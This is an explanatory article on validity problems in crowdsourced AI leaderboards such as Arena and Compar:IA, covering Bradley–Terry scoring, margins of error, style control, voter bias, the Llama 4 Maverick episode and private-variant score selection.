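# Validity problems in crowdsourced AI benchmarks and leaderboards

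## How public voting sites and red-teaming contests work, and what validity means

Crowdsourced evaluation is the testing of AI models by people who choose to take part. It developed alongside an older method, the benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. It is mostly used to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers often quote the results when they launch a new model.

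Crowdsourced AI evaluation takes three forms. On a voting site, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and pick the answer they prefer. The best known is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, then became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* is another public leaderboard built on votes. In a red-teaming contest, the organiser sets rules the model should follow, contestants write prompts to make it break them, and a judge (a person or a program) decides whether each attempt succeeded. Contests usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeeded, though they differ in how they count. The hacker convention DEF CON and the security company Gray Swan have both hosted such contests. For a crowd-written exam, such as Humanity's Last Exam, organisers invite specialists to submit hard questions with answers and build a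 test from the best.

The crowd does a different job in each case. Arena's visitors write the questions and judge the answers, so both the questions and the judgments depend on who visits. Contestants supply the attacks, while the organiser's rules determine what counts as a success. Exam contributors supply questions but take no part in the scoring, which is done against an answer key, as in any other benchmark.

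Dissatisfaction with fixed tests motivated much of this. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) complained in *Chatbot Arena*, their paper on the voting site, that questions with one right answer leave out the open-ended requests people bring to a chatbot. Test questions also leak into the text that developers train on, so a high score may reflect memory, and for many complex tasks nobody can write down a definitive answer. Models were also reaching top marks on the standard tests, which then no longer distinguished between them. Expert judges could have helped, but their time is scarce. Graduate students at Berkeley who checked and compared answers for Chiang and colleagues took three to five minutes per pair. At that pace, the roughly 240,000 votes the site had gathered by January 2024 would have taken 12,000 to 20,000 hours.

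### From a prompt to a vote

Each comparison on Arena is called a battle. A visitor types a prompt on any subject, with no suggestions from the site, and two models answer side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of how voters' standards change, lists the four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site shows the models' names after the vote. It then draws new models for the next response, according to Arena's help page *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (September 2026).

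The platform chooses which two models to pair. The early system favoured models of similar strength, because the result of a lopsided match is easy to guess and a vote on it adds little. Chiang and colleagues tested a refined version of this rule in a simulation. Random pairing needed 54% more votes than their method to estimate the win rates between pairs of models to a set precision, but for the overall scores their method saved only about 5%.

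Arena hides the models' names to stop people from voting for a brand. According to its *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings. In the founding paper's data, a keyword filter removed conversations that mentioned a model or company name. The site doesn't limit how many votes one person may cast, so a visitor who votes five hundred times has more influence on the rankings than one who votes once.

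In March 2026, Arena began an experiment that turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. Since May, some of its votes have come from these battles. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes their prompts as longer and harder than the usual ones, with more coding. The extra votes narrow the margins of error, but they also change the mix of tasks behind the score.

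The text leaderboard of 21 August 2026 had more than 7.9 million votes on 394 models, according to *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026), a report by the Iranian news agency Mehr News.

### From votes to a score

At its launch the site borrowed the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game. Ratings of that kind depend on the order in which the games took place. Arena later moved to the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of 1952 that fits one strength per player to all the results at once. The chess scale survived the change. In the form that LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the launch post from the research group that built the site, gave for Elo, if model A has score a and model B has score b, then

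P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

Here P is the share of decisive votes (those that name a winner) that A should receive. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is 0.562, and 1/1.562 is 0.64, so A should win about 64% of the decisive votes. If A leads by 11 points, the exponent is −0.0275 and P is 0.516, or about 52%, which is close to an even split.

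| Lead in points | Expected share of decisive votes |
|---|---|
| 11 | 52% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The formula uses only the difference between two models' scores, so a score of 1500 means nothing on its own, and adding 200 points to every model's score would not change any prediction. Chiang and colleagues write the formula with natural exponentials instead of powers of ten, so one unit on their scale equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 points.

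The software chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. If there are only two models and A wins 64 of 100 decisive votes, A scores 100 points above B. With hundreds of models, the scores must fit all the pairings at once, so a model's score also depends on battles it was not in. For example, if A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the fit puts A 200 points above C and predicts that A will win 76% of their votes, even if A and C have never been paired. Chiang and colleagues also weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would draw that pair, so that frequent pairings do not dominate. Arena-Rank, the ranking code that Arena later released as open source, likewise reweights models with few battles. It also extends the statistical model to cover style control, which removes the estimated effect of an answer's length and formatting.

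Predicting how A and C would compare from their separate records is only as reliable as the assumptions behind the prediction. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), which describes an arena for Basque, states one assumption, that a model's performance stays constant over time. But developers can change a model without changing its name. Many of Arena's entries are fixed versions, which guards against unannounced changes to the model but not against changes in the public that judges it.

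The formula also puts all quality on one scale. If voters preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores could reproduce their votes. A more ordinary problem is that the gap between two models varies with the task. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another version of GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on Python game programming and 53.3% on film recommendations. Under the formula, those win rates correspond to leads of nearly 590 points and about 23 points. The exact figures are unreliable because the samples are small and the judge was a version of one of the models being compared, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. A single overall score averages over these gaps, so it changes when visitors bring different prompts.

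Two models that were never compared directly can be ranked against each other only through the opponents they share, and those opponents should have faced similar prompts and voters each time. Arena continually adds and retires models, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the site, argues that retiring them makes the rankings less reliable for this reason. Still, the Bradley–Terry model suits an arena better than it suits some of its other uses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) contrasts Arena, where the same models are compared repeatedly, with the training of reward models (programs that grade a chatbot's answers), where each answer is typically compared with another only once.

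### From a score to a rank

Arena prints a margin next to each score, which marks out a 95% confidence interval. If the same number of votes were drawn over and over from the same visitors with the same kinds of prompts, about 95 in 100 of the intervals computed this way would contain the score that an endless supply of such votes would produce. The margin does not cover people who do not visit Arena, or the tasks they would bring. Chiang and colleagues chose the "sandwich" estimator, whose intervals hold in large samples even when real win rates do not follow the Bradley–Terry formula. In that case, the intervals apply to the best-fitting scores, which may still describe the voters badly.

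Arena explained in a post on its ranking method that the published rank has two parts. The raw rank sorts models by score. The rank spread gives the best and worst positions that the intervals allow. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, and its worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the lower end of its own.

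The table for late November 2026 shows how uncertain a model's rank can be. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest on a Chinese technology site, lists Google's Gemini 4 Neon in third place with 1512 points and a margin of 8, so its interval runs from 1504 to 1520. The intervals for the two models above it start at 1517 and 1515, both below 1520, so Neon might be first. All seven models from fourth to tenth place have intervals that extend above 1504, so Neon might also be tenth or lower. Third and tenth place are 11 points apart, which means the higher-ranked model would be expected to win 52% of decisive votes between the two.

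### Random error and bias

More votes shrink the margins. When a model meets opponents whose strength is well established and about equal to its own, the 95% margin is roughly 680 points divided by the square root of its number of votes, so halving the margin takes four times as many votes. Gemini 4 Carbon, first in that November table, had 4,255 votes. The rule gives it a margin of 10.4 points, and the published margin was 10. Claude Opus 4.6 had 84,109 votes. The rule gives it a margin of 2.3 points, and the published margin was 3.

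Random error comes from the luck of which visitors happened to vote on which day. Bias pushes votes in the same direction each time, so votes that share it cluster around the wrong value. In the votes from its converted chats, Arena found that visitors favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Arena corrected for both biases by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry fit that estimate each effect and remove it from the scores. It could do this because it records which answer was on the left and which company made the earlier model, but it has no such record of what visitors would have needed to know to judge an answer well.

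Careless voting can also bias the results. Chiang and colleagues drew 160 battles at random between GPT-4-Turbo and weaker models and had two experts judge them blind, using a search engine to check facts. The crowd agreed with the experts in 73% to 83% of cases, while the experts agreed with each other in 79% and 90%. The paper took this as evidence of decent vote quality and attributed most of the remaining gap to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. But GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of the crowd's votes against Llama-2-13b, compared with 89% and 87% of the experts' votes. In Arena points, that is a lead of about 250 from the crowd's votes and 330 to 370 from the experts'. The crowd also favoured GPT-4-Turbo less than the experts did against GPT-3.5-Turbo. Voters who miss errors pull win rates towards one half, which shrinks the better model's lead, and more votes of the same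 kind would only measure that smaller lead more precisely. The models may still be ranked in the right order if missed errors help them all equally, but a model whose mistakes are unusually hard to spot would gain on the rest.

### Validity, self-selection and Goodhart's law

A score can be precise and still not measure what people think it measures. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, a concept they developed to justify tests of things that can't be observed directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity for benchmarks as how well a score supports claims about the thing it is meant to measure. The paper's main example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems that developers have used to test reasoning. Solving them also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic. When other researchers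 wrote new problems of the same type, models did markedly worse on them, probably because the original problems had leaked into training data. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they are less confident that it measures logical reasoning.

Two common checks on construct validity are whether a test's scores agree with those of other tests of the same quality (convergent validity) and whether they are independent of scores on tests of different qualities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to fifty-six AI benchmarks. The second check is harder for Arena to pass. If longer answers win more votes whatever they contain, the score partly measures length, which is why style control exists.

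A result has external validity if it holds for people, tasks and settings outside the test. AIME, an American mathematics contest that developers often use to test models, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle. Bean and colleagues point out that a good result there would not predict performance on problems with large numbers, where language models struggle. Arena makes a broad claim of external validity in a help page on its leaderboards, saying that the rankings reflect how models perform in practical use because they come from real user comparisons. The founding paper was more careful. It warned that prompts typed into a chat page might not resemble the use of models inside companies or in specialised fields, and noted that the study covered helpfulness but not safety.

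Self-selection occurs when people choose for themselves to be in a sample, so they may differ from the people to whom the results are applied. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. A hospital or tax office that consults the leaderboard serves a different public. According to Arena's FAQ, more votes make the leaderboard more "reliable and representative". More votes do improve reliability, if that means narrower margins of error, but representativeness depends on who votes, so more votes from the same enthusiasts don't improve it.

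Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Similarly, a test score may track quality well until developers try to raise it, as when Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Arena that was tuned for conversation. This can happen without bad faith. Bean and colleagues describe how a research field that keeps whatever raises the score on a popular benchmark will slowly collect methods suited to that benchmark.

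### How other benchmarks fare

Conventional benchmarks can have these problems too, though Arena's critics sometimes write as though they don't. The broadest evidence is Bean and colleagues' review. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened these for relevance, leaving 522. Then 29 specialists read those papers and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one.

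One reviewer coded each paper using a fixed questionnaire about the quality being tested, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. A second reviewer repeated this for 46 randomly chosen papers. Their agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is moderate, so differences of a few percentage points in the results are too small to rely on.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. But 47.8% of those definitions concerned contested ideas, such as "harmlessness", so only about four papers in ten offered a definition that most specialists would accept. Just over half, 53.4%, gave any evidence or argument that the benchmark measured its target. About a third compared their results with another benchmark that measured the same quality, and about a third with human performance. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used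 error margins or statistical tests to compare models, so most of the rankings in these papers lacked even the error margins that Arena prints beside each score.

The crowd can have caused very little of this, since 81.3% of the benchmarks in the review relied at least partly on exact matches with an answer key and only 13.0% used human ratings at all. Convenience sampling, the test-maker's counterpart to self-selection, was also common. Of the papers, 12.3% took their questions solely from readily available data, and another 27.0% did so in part.

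The review acknowledges that it leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, and that its automated screening may have discarded relevant papers. It also records only what papers reported, and a sound benchmark can have a thin write-up. *Measuring what matters*, a web summary of the same work (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), therefore goes too far in stating that most benchmarks do not measure what matters. The coding supports a weaker claim, that about half of the papers gave readers no reason to think their benchmarks do.

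Arena would get mixed marks on the same questionnaire. It publishes margins of error, and its visitors write new prompts every day, so there is no fixed set of questions to leak. It is less clear about what it is meant to measure. The target is described as human preference in one part of the founding paper, helpfulness in another, and performance in practical use on the help page. Arena uses a single number for all three.

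## Llama 4 Maverick and what wins a vote

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in early April 2025. Meta reported that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on Arena, according to the announcement as copied by the programmer Simon Willison to his blog. That score put it in second place, but the Maverick that Meta offered for download was a different version, which had not yet appeared on Arena.

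Testers soon reported that Maverick performed very differently on Arena than on other platforms, even with the instructions Meta recommended, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. The answers were consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. In a post attacking Arena, Surge AI, a company that sells paid human annotation, gives the example of a user who asked what time it was. The tuned Maverick replied with a bulleted list of options, with bold text and emojis, and never answered the question.

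In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April, Arena criticised Meta for not making clear that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also promised to update its rules and added the downloadable version to the site. By 12 April that version ranked 32nd, behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model*.

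Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that the one on Arena was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. But Meta did not tell readers that the result didn't apply to the model they could download. It had also tried 27 private variants on Arena before the launch. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He attributed the uneven quality to outside services that were still adjusting their installations. That may explain some of the complaints, but it can't explain the whole gap, because by Meta's own account the model on Arena was a different version.

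The released Maverick ranked 32nd on Arena, but it wasn't necessarily a poor model. It ranked 15th of 101 models at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. The two lists contain different models, so the positions aren't directly comparable. Still, votes and fixed tests were already ordering models differently. Maverick scored above Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a separate index of seven standard tests, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked below the older Qwen 2.5 on Arena.

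### How style control works

Arena had started to study the effect of presentation eight months earlier. Its researchers introduced style control in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), in answer to users who wondered why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The method adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula, written here with natural exponentials:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

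β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, as in the ordinary formula. Each z is the difference between the two answers in a single battle on one of four features: length, number of headers, number of bold passages and number of lists. Each γ is the weight of the corresponding feature in the votes.

LMSYS calculates each difference as (a − b) / (a + b), where a and b are the values for the two answers. It counts length in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give a difference of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. Both gaps are 20 tokens, but a reader would notice only the second. LMSYS then rescales all four features so that one unit is one standard deviation (a typical difference between two answers), which allows the coefficients to be compared.

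The software fits the strengths and the coefficients together. It can separate a model's strength from the effect of length because a model's answers vary in length from battle to battle. If model A beats model B more often when A's answer is longer, the coefficient for length goes up. The fitted strengths are the style-controlled scores.

For example, suppose A wins 60% of its decisive votes against B, a lead of about 70 Arena points, and A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer but no more heavily formatted. LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length, so the extra length is worth about 43 points. That leaves A with a lead of about 27 points. If both models wrote answers of equal length, the formula predicts that A would win about 54% of the votes.

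Length had by far the largest coefficient of the four:

| Feature | All four features in the fit | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

The coefficient for lists falls by nearly three quarters when the fit includes answer length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so when the fit omits length, the coefficient for lists partly reflects votes that length would explain equally well.

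Some models' ranks changed substantially. In the overall table, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. A version of GPT-4o stayed first, but on a subset of harder prompts Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie it for first. LMSYS also said Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially, though it stayed 6th overall and moved only from 4th to 3rd on the harder prompts.

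The Decoder reported that the experimental version of Maverick fell from second place to fifth with style control on, still far above the released version's later rank of 32nd. Length and formatting, as Arena measured them, therefore probably explain only a small part of the difference between the two versions, though The Decoder doesn't say whether the later rank included style control. The experimental version may have given better answers, or voters may have liked something about its manner that the four features did not capture.

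LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) extended the method by adding the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which a Google model sorted into five classes from very negative to very positive. Experimental Maverick and Grok-3 dropped in the new ranking, and the drier Claude 3.7 rose. In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But the coefficient for very positive tone was only 0.029, while the one for length remained at 0.238. The coefficient for emojis was −0.004, which is close to zero, so emojis may have been typical of Maverick's answers without winning it many votes.

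The main text leaderboard now appears to use style control by default, though Arena's changelog, which starts in July 2025, does not record the switch. In August 2025, Arena set its leaderboard for models with web search to the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, because style affected votes there differently from ordinary chat. Arena has since added corrections for answer position and shared company, so the published score now reflects several adjustments rather than a simple count of wins. Scale AI also found strong preferences for length and formatting on its own voting site. According to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, it adjusts for both, and for how long an answer takes to load.

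### The votes on Compar:IA

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) is the most detailed study of what voters reward. It analyses 137,293 decisive votes on French-language conversations from Compar:IA, a voting site much like Arena that the French Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate opened to the public in October 2024. The study raises doubts about style control, which Compar:IA applies by default. Zilinskas works at Compar:IA and so had no obvious interest in raising those doubts.

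For each vote, the researchers rebuilt only the text that the voter could see at that moment. They measured its length, five kinds of formatting, and several properties of the language, such as readability and sentence length. Then they fitted the Bradley–Terry model with these features added, much as Arena does. The ranking covers 116 models, each with at least 100 battles.

The table gives the change in the odds of winning (wins divided by losses) when the two answers differ by one standard deviation. An 11% increase in the odds raises an even chance of winning to 52.6%.

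| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |

The last column uses the 127,092 battles for which the researchers had every measurement. Except for code blocks, the estimates shrink from left to right because the features overlap. An answer with headers usually has bold text and lists too, and tends to be long. The large effect of lists in the first column mostly disappears once the fit accounts for the features that usually come with them.

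Length raised the odds of winning a vote by 8.3% in the full fit. It mattered much more among short answers (+44.6%) than among long ones (+6.3%), so extra words seem to win fewer votes once an answer is long. The 8.3% figure can't be compared with LMSYS's coefficient because the two groups scaled length differences in different ways.

Varied vocabulary, which Arena's style control ignores, had the strongest stable effect. Zilinskas and colleagues measured it as the share of different words in a moving window of 50, so that long answers would not score lower just for repeating words. A difference of one standard deviation raised the odds of winning a vote by 16.8%. The effect remained when they removed common function words, and when they removed capitalised words as a rough way to exclude names. But varied vocabulary may also reflect specific, technical content, in which case voters would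 be rewarding substance.

The additional variables did not make individual votes much easier to predict. The fit with formatting alone correctly predicted the winner in 63.5% of the battles used to fit it, compared with 64.2% for the full fit. Many votes must depend on things the researchers did not measure, including the quality of the answer.

The ranking was more sensitive. With formatting controlled, Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Because many models have nearly equal scores, these jumps are less serious than they look. The raw and formatting-controlled scores favoured different models in only 5.3% of the battles.

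### Whether adjusted rankings track capability better

On Compar:IA's live leaderboard of 27 July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. A ranking can't be validated by the opinions it was supposed to test, even though people who already believe GPT-5.3 is the stronger model will find the adjusted list more convincing. Some odd results also remained. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, stayed in 4th place, well above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

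Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that do not use votes. If formatting mainly misleads voters, removing its effect should bring the rankings closer to the benchmarks. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Benchmark | Models in common | Raw ranking | Formatting controlled | Full adjustment |
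|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation in all seven rows. The differences are small and every confidence interval includes zero, so the results don't establish that the adjustment made the ranking worse. The seven results also aren't independent, because many of the same models appear in several rows. The first row is the most informative because it has the most models, 38. Its confidence interval for the change runs from −0.079 to +0.054, so a large improvement among those models is unlikely.

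The models matched to the Epoch index did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so the comparison can't show whether the most striking moves on the live leaderboard were improvements. The researchers also compared their rankings with Arena's. The formatting control raised the agreement slightly, by 0.008 to 0.072, but again none of the differences could be distinguished from chance.

### Surge AI's 500 votes

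Surge AI criticized the quality of the votes more directly. It reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Its post describes voters who skim for two seconds, don't check facts, and reward long answers with bold headers and emojis. In one of its two examples, the losing answer correctly placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* at Dorothy's arrival in Oz, while the winning answer put it in a later scene. In the other, the winning answer claimed that a round 9-inch cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, although the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

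Voters clearly erred in both examples. The 52% is much harder to interpret, since Surge does not say how it chose the 500 votes, who re-read them, what standard they applied or how they treated ties. It also gives no measurements to support the two-second figure. Surge has a commercial interest too, since it sells the work of paid annotators, and developers who lose faith in unpaid voters may well turn to paid ones.

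If the 500 votes were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 4 points either way. Surge's 52% would then suggest that Arena's votes contain no information about which answer was better, because a careful reader would also disagree with about half of a set of coin tosses. That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper's check, in which the crowd agreed with experts in 73% to 83% of cases. However, those battles set a strong model against weaker ones, which made the better answer easier to spot. Between two good models, many votes are close calls, and experts would disagree with each other on some of them. The figure would be higher still if Surge counted every vote for a tie as a mistake whenever its own readers had a favourite. Without knowing Surge's method, nobody can tell how much of the 52% comes from careless voters.

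*Style Over Substance*, by Wu and Aji, provides other evidence that people misjudge flawed answers. Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to rate machine-written answers with deliberate flaws, and reported a worrying bias in how factual errors affected the ratings. Their experiment has an advantage over Surge's re-reading because they inserted the errors themselves and knew where they were.

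### Style as bias and as part of a good answer

Whether style control improves a leaderboard depends on why voters prefer long, formatted answers. It removes a bias if presentation sways voters regardless of content, but if better models write fuller and clearer answers, it removes part of what makes them better. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that they can't determine from their data which explanation is correct.

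Length is the hardest feature to classify as style or substance. The blogger Sean Goedecke argues that voters put too much weight on style, and that longer answers seem better because they contain more facts, "even though that’s purely a stylistic choice". But for someone who wants to understand a subject, relevant extra facts are part of the substance. LMSYS raised a similar problem with its own method, style control. A model that writes out its reasoning step by step will often give a longer and better answer, and style control would remove some of the credit for it.

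The French votes also suggest that people like formatting when it is useful. Code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13.1% on coding requests and lowered them by 6.1% on writing tasks. Bold text helped with explanations and summaries but showed no clear benefit in translations, where there is little reason to use it. These figures are rough because the researchers sorted the prompts by keywords and did not check how accurate the sorting was.

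Other results from the same votes fit the idea of bias better. Most people voted after a single exchange, and among them bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8%. Among those who continued the conversation, the figure was only 3.1%, while the effect of varied vocabulary hardly changed. Formatting may matter more when voters have seen little else. But users choose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in what they asked or how good the first answers were.

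A site could settle much of this by showing voters the same content with or without formatting, chosen at random, and checking whether the votes change. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of this sort, and in 2026 Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for one.

Arena can answer that it measures preference, and that a preference for a well-presented answer is as real as any other. LMSYS made this point when it introduced style control, writing that "it’s not just what you say, but how you say it". On this defence, Surge's objection does not count against Arena, because a vote for a confident mistake still accurately records what the voter preferred. Compar:IA likewise describes its ranking as a measure of preference, not of accuracy or technical ability.

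The defence is sound if Arena claims only to record preferences, but it has claimed more. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena described its mission as "truthful and scientific evaluation" of models. LMSYS also described the style-controlled scores as closer to a model's "intrinsic ability", which is a claim about the model rather than the voters' tastes. The raw ranking is the more natural choice for recording preference, since people receive a model's answers with their length and formatting intact. The adjusted ranking estimates how people would vote if both answers had the same length and layout. This helps show how far a model's place depends on presentation, and Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that sites publish both rankings.

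Neither ranking measures correctness. Style control estimates how much length and layout contribute to a model's wins, but a vote for the answer with the wrong cake pan still counts as a win. Arena could correct for that mistake only if it knew which answer was right.

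## Private testing and score selection on Arena

The figure of 27 private Meta variants comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which Shivalika Singh and twelve co-authors published in 2025, shortly after the Maverick launch. The paper argues that a few large companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best score. It also argues that these companies received far more of Arena's data, which could help them train models to do well on Arena, and that Arena stopped using most older models in battles without announcing it.

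Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere's models compete on Arena. The paper discloses this and explains that the study grew out of Cohere's own experience. In late 2024, Cohere's researchers noticed that their open model Aya Expanse appeared in fewer battles than commercial models. They asked the organisers about this and learned that some companies were testing several variants privately. Cohere had a motive to find fault with Arena, but it also had records of its own models' battles that most outsiders lacked.

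The researchers combined about 2 million past battles, most of which Arena had released, with 5,800 they collected from the live site between January and March 2025. They also used the public leaderboard's history and about 197,000 prompts that Arena had sent to Cohere's models. The audit covers 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena leaves battles with private models out of its public data, so the researchers could identify those models only from the live-site battles.

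### Who tested private variants

The researchers asked each unnamed model who had made it, and attributed it to a company if it named that company consistently across several prompts. This method is approximate because models sometimes misidentify their maker. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta (all in March 2025), 10 from Google, 4 from Cohere that they had entered for their own experiments, and 1 from the startup Reka. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images. LMArena disputed several of the paper's numbers in its reply, but not this count.

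Private testing was common by then. According to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, visitors had evaluated more than 400 public models and taken part in more than 300 pre-release tests.

Singh and colleagues called the testing of many variants an "unstated policy". LMArena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The rules LMSYS (2024) published did allow companies to test unreleased models anonymously. But in the same reply, LMArena promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that the existing rules did not make this clear.

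LMArena also denied favouring large laboratories. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that the largest submitted more because they built more models. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as it had for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only certain developers knew about the option. This is weak evidence, because a university group with one model to release has little reason to test 27 variants. Still, Arena had not clearly written down the rule, so companies in regular contact with its staff would have found it easier to use.

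### How much luck adds to the best score

A company that publishes only its best score gains an advantage even if all its variants are equally good. If every variant has the same true score, β, each measured score is β plus a random error with standard deviation σ, because each variant is tested on a different sample of prompts and voters. The highest score then belongs to the variant with the most favorable error, and the company publishes that score.

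If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance that all N of them are below x standard deviations is Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the chance for a single error. The average of the largest error follows from this:

E[best score] = β + c(N) × σ, where c(N) = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ is the height of the bell curve at x. The factor c(N) is about 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27, and 2.25 for 50. It grows slowly because a new variant raises the top score only if it beats the luckiest one so far.

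The 95% margin of error calculated earlier is roughly 680 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. That margin is 1.96 standard deviations, so the standard deviation (σ) is about 347 points divided by the same square root. With 1,500 votes, σ is about 9 points, and the best of ten equally strong variants would score about 14 points above its true value on average.

| Equal variants tested | Gain at 1,000 votes each | Gain at 1,500 votes each | Gain at 3,000 votes each |
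|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 5 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 14 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 18 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 20 points | 14 points |

The calculation assumes independent errors, which is more reasonable for Arena, where each variant gets its own prompts and voters, than for a fixed test. Variants of one model tend to miss the same questions on a fixed test, so their scores rise and fall together and picking the best one raises the reported score less. Yang and Chen (2026) calculated in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that 27 such variants need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are.

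LMArena's own estimate is close to the one in the table. Starting from real Arena data, it simulated identical submissions and reported a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, compared with 14 from the formula. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note, assumes that every model has at least 3,000 battles. But LMArena said in its reply that it had been announcing scores after 2,000 votes, and its later rules require only 1,000.

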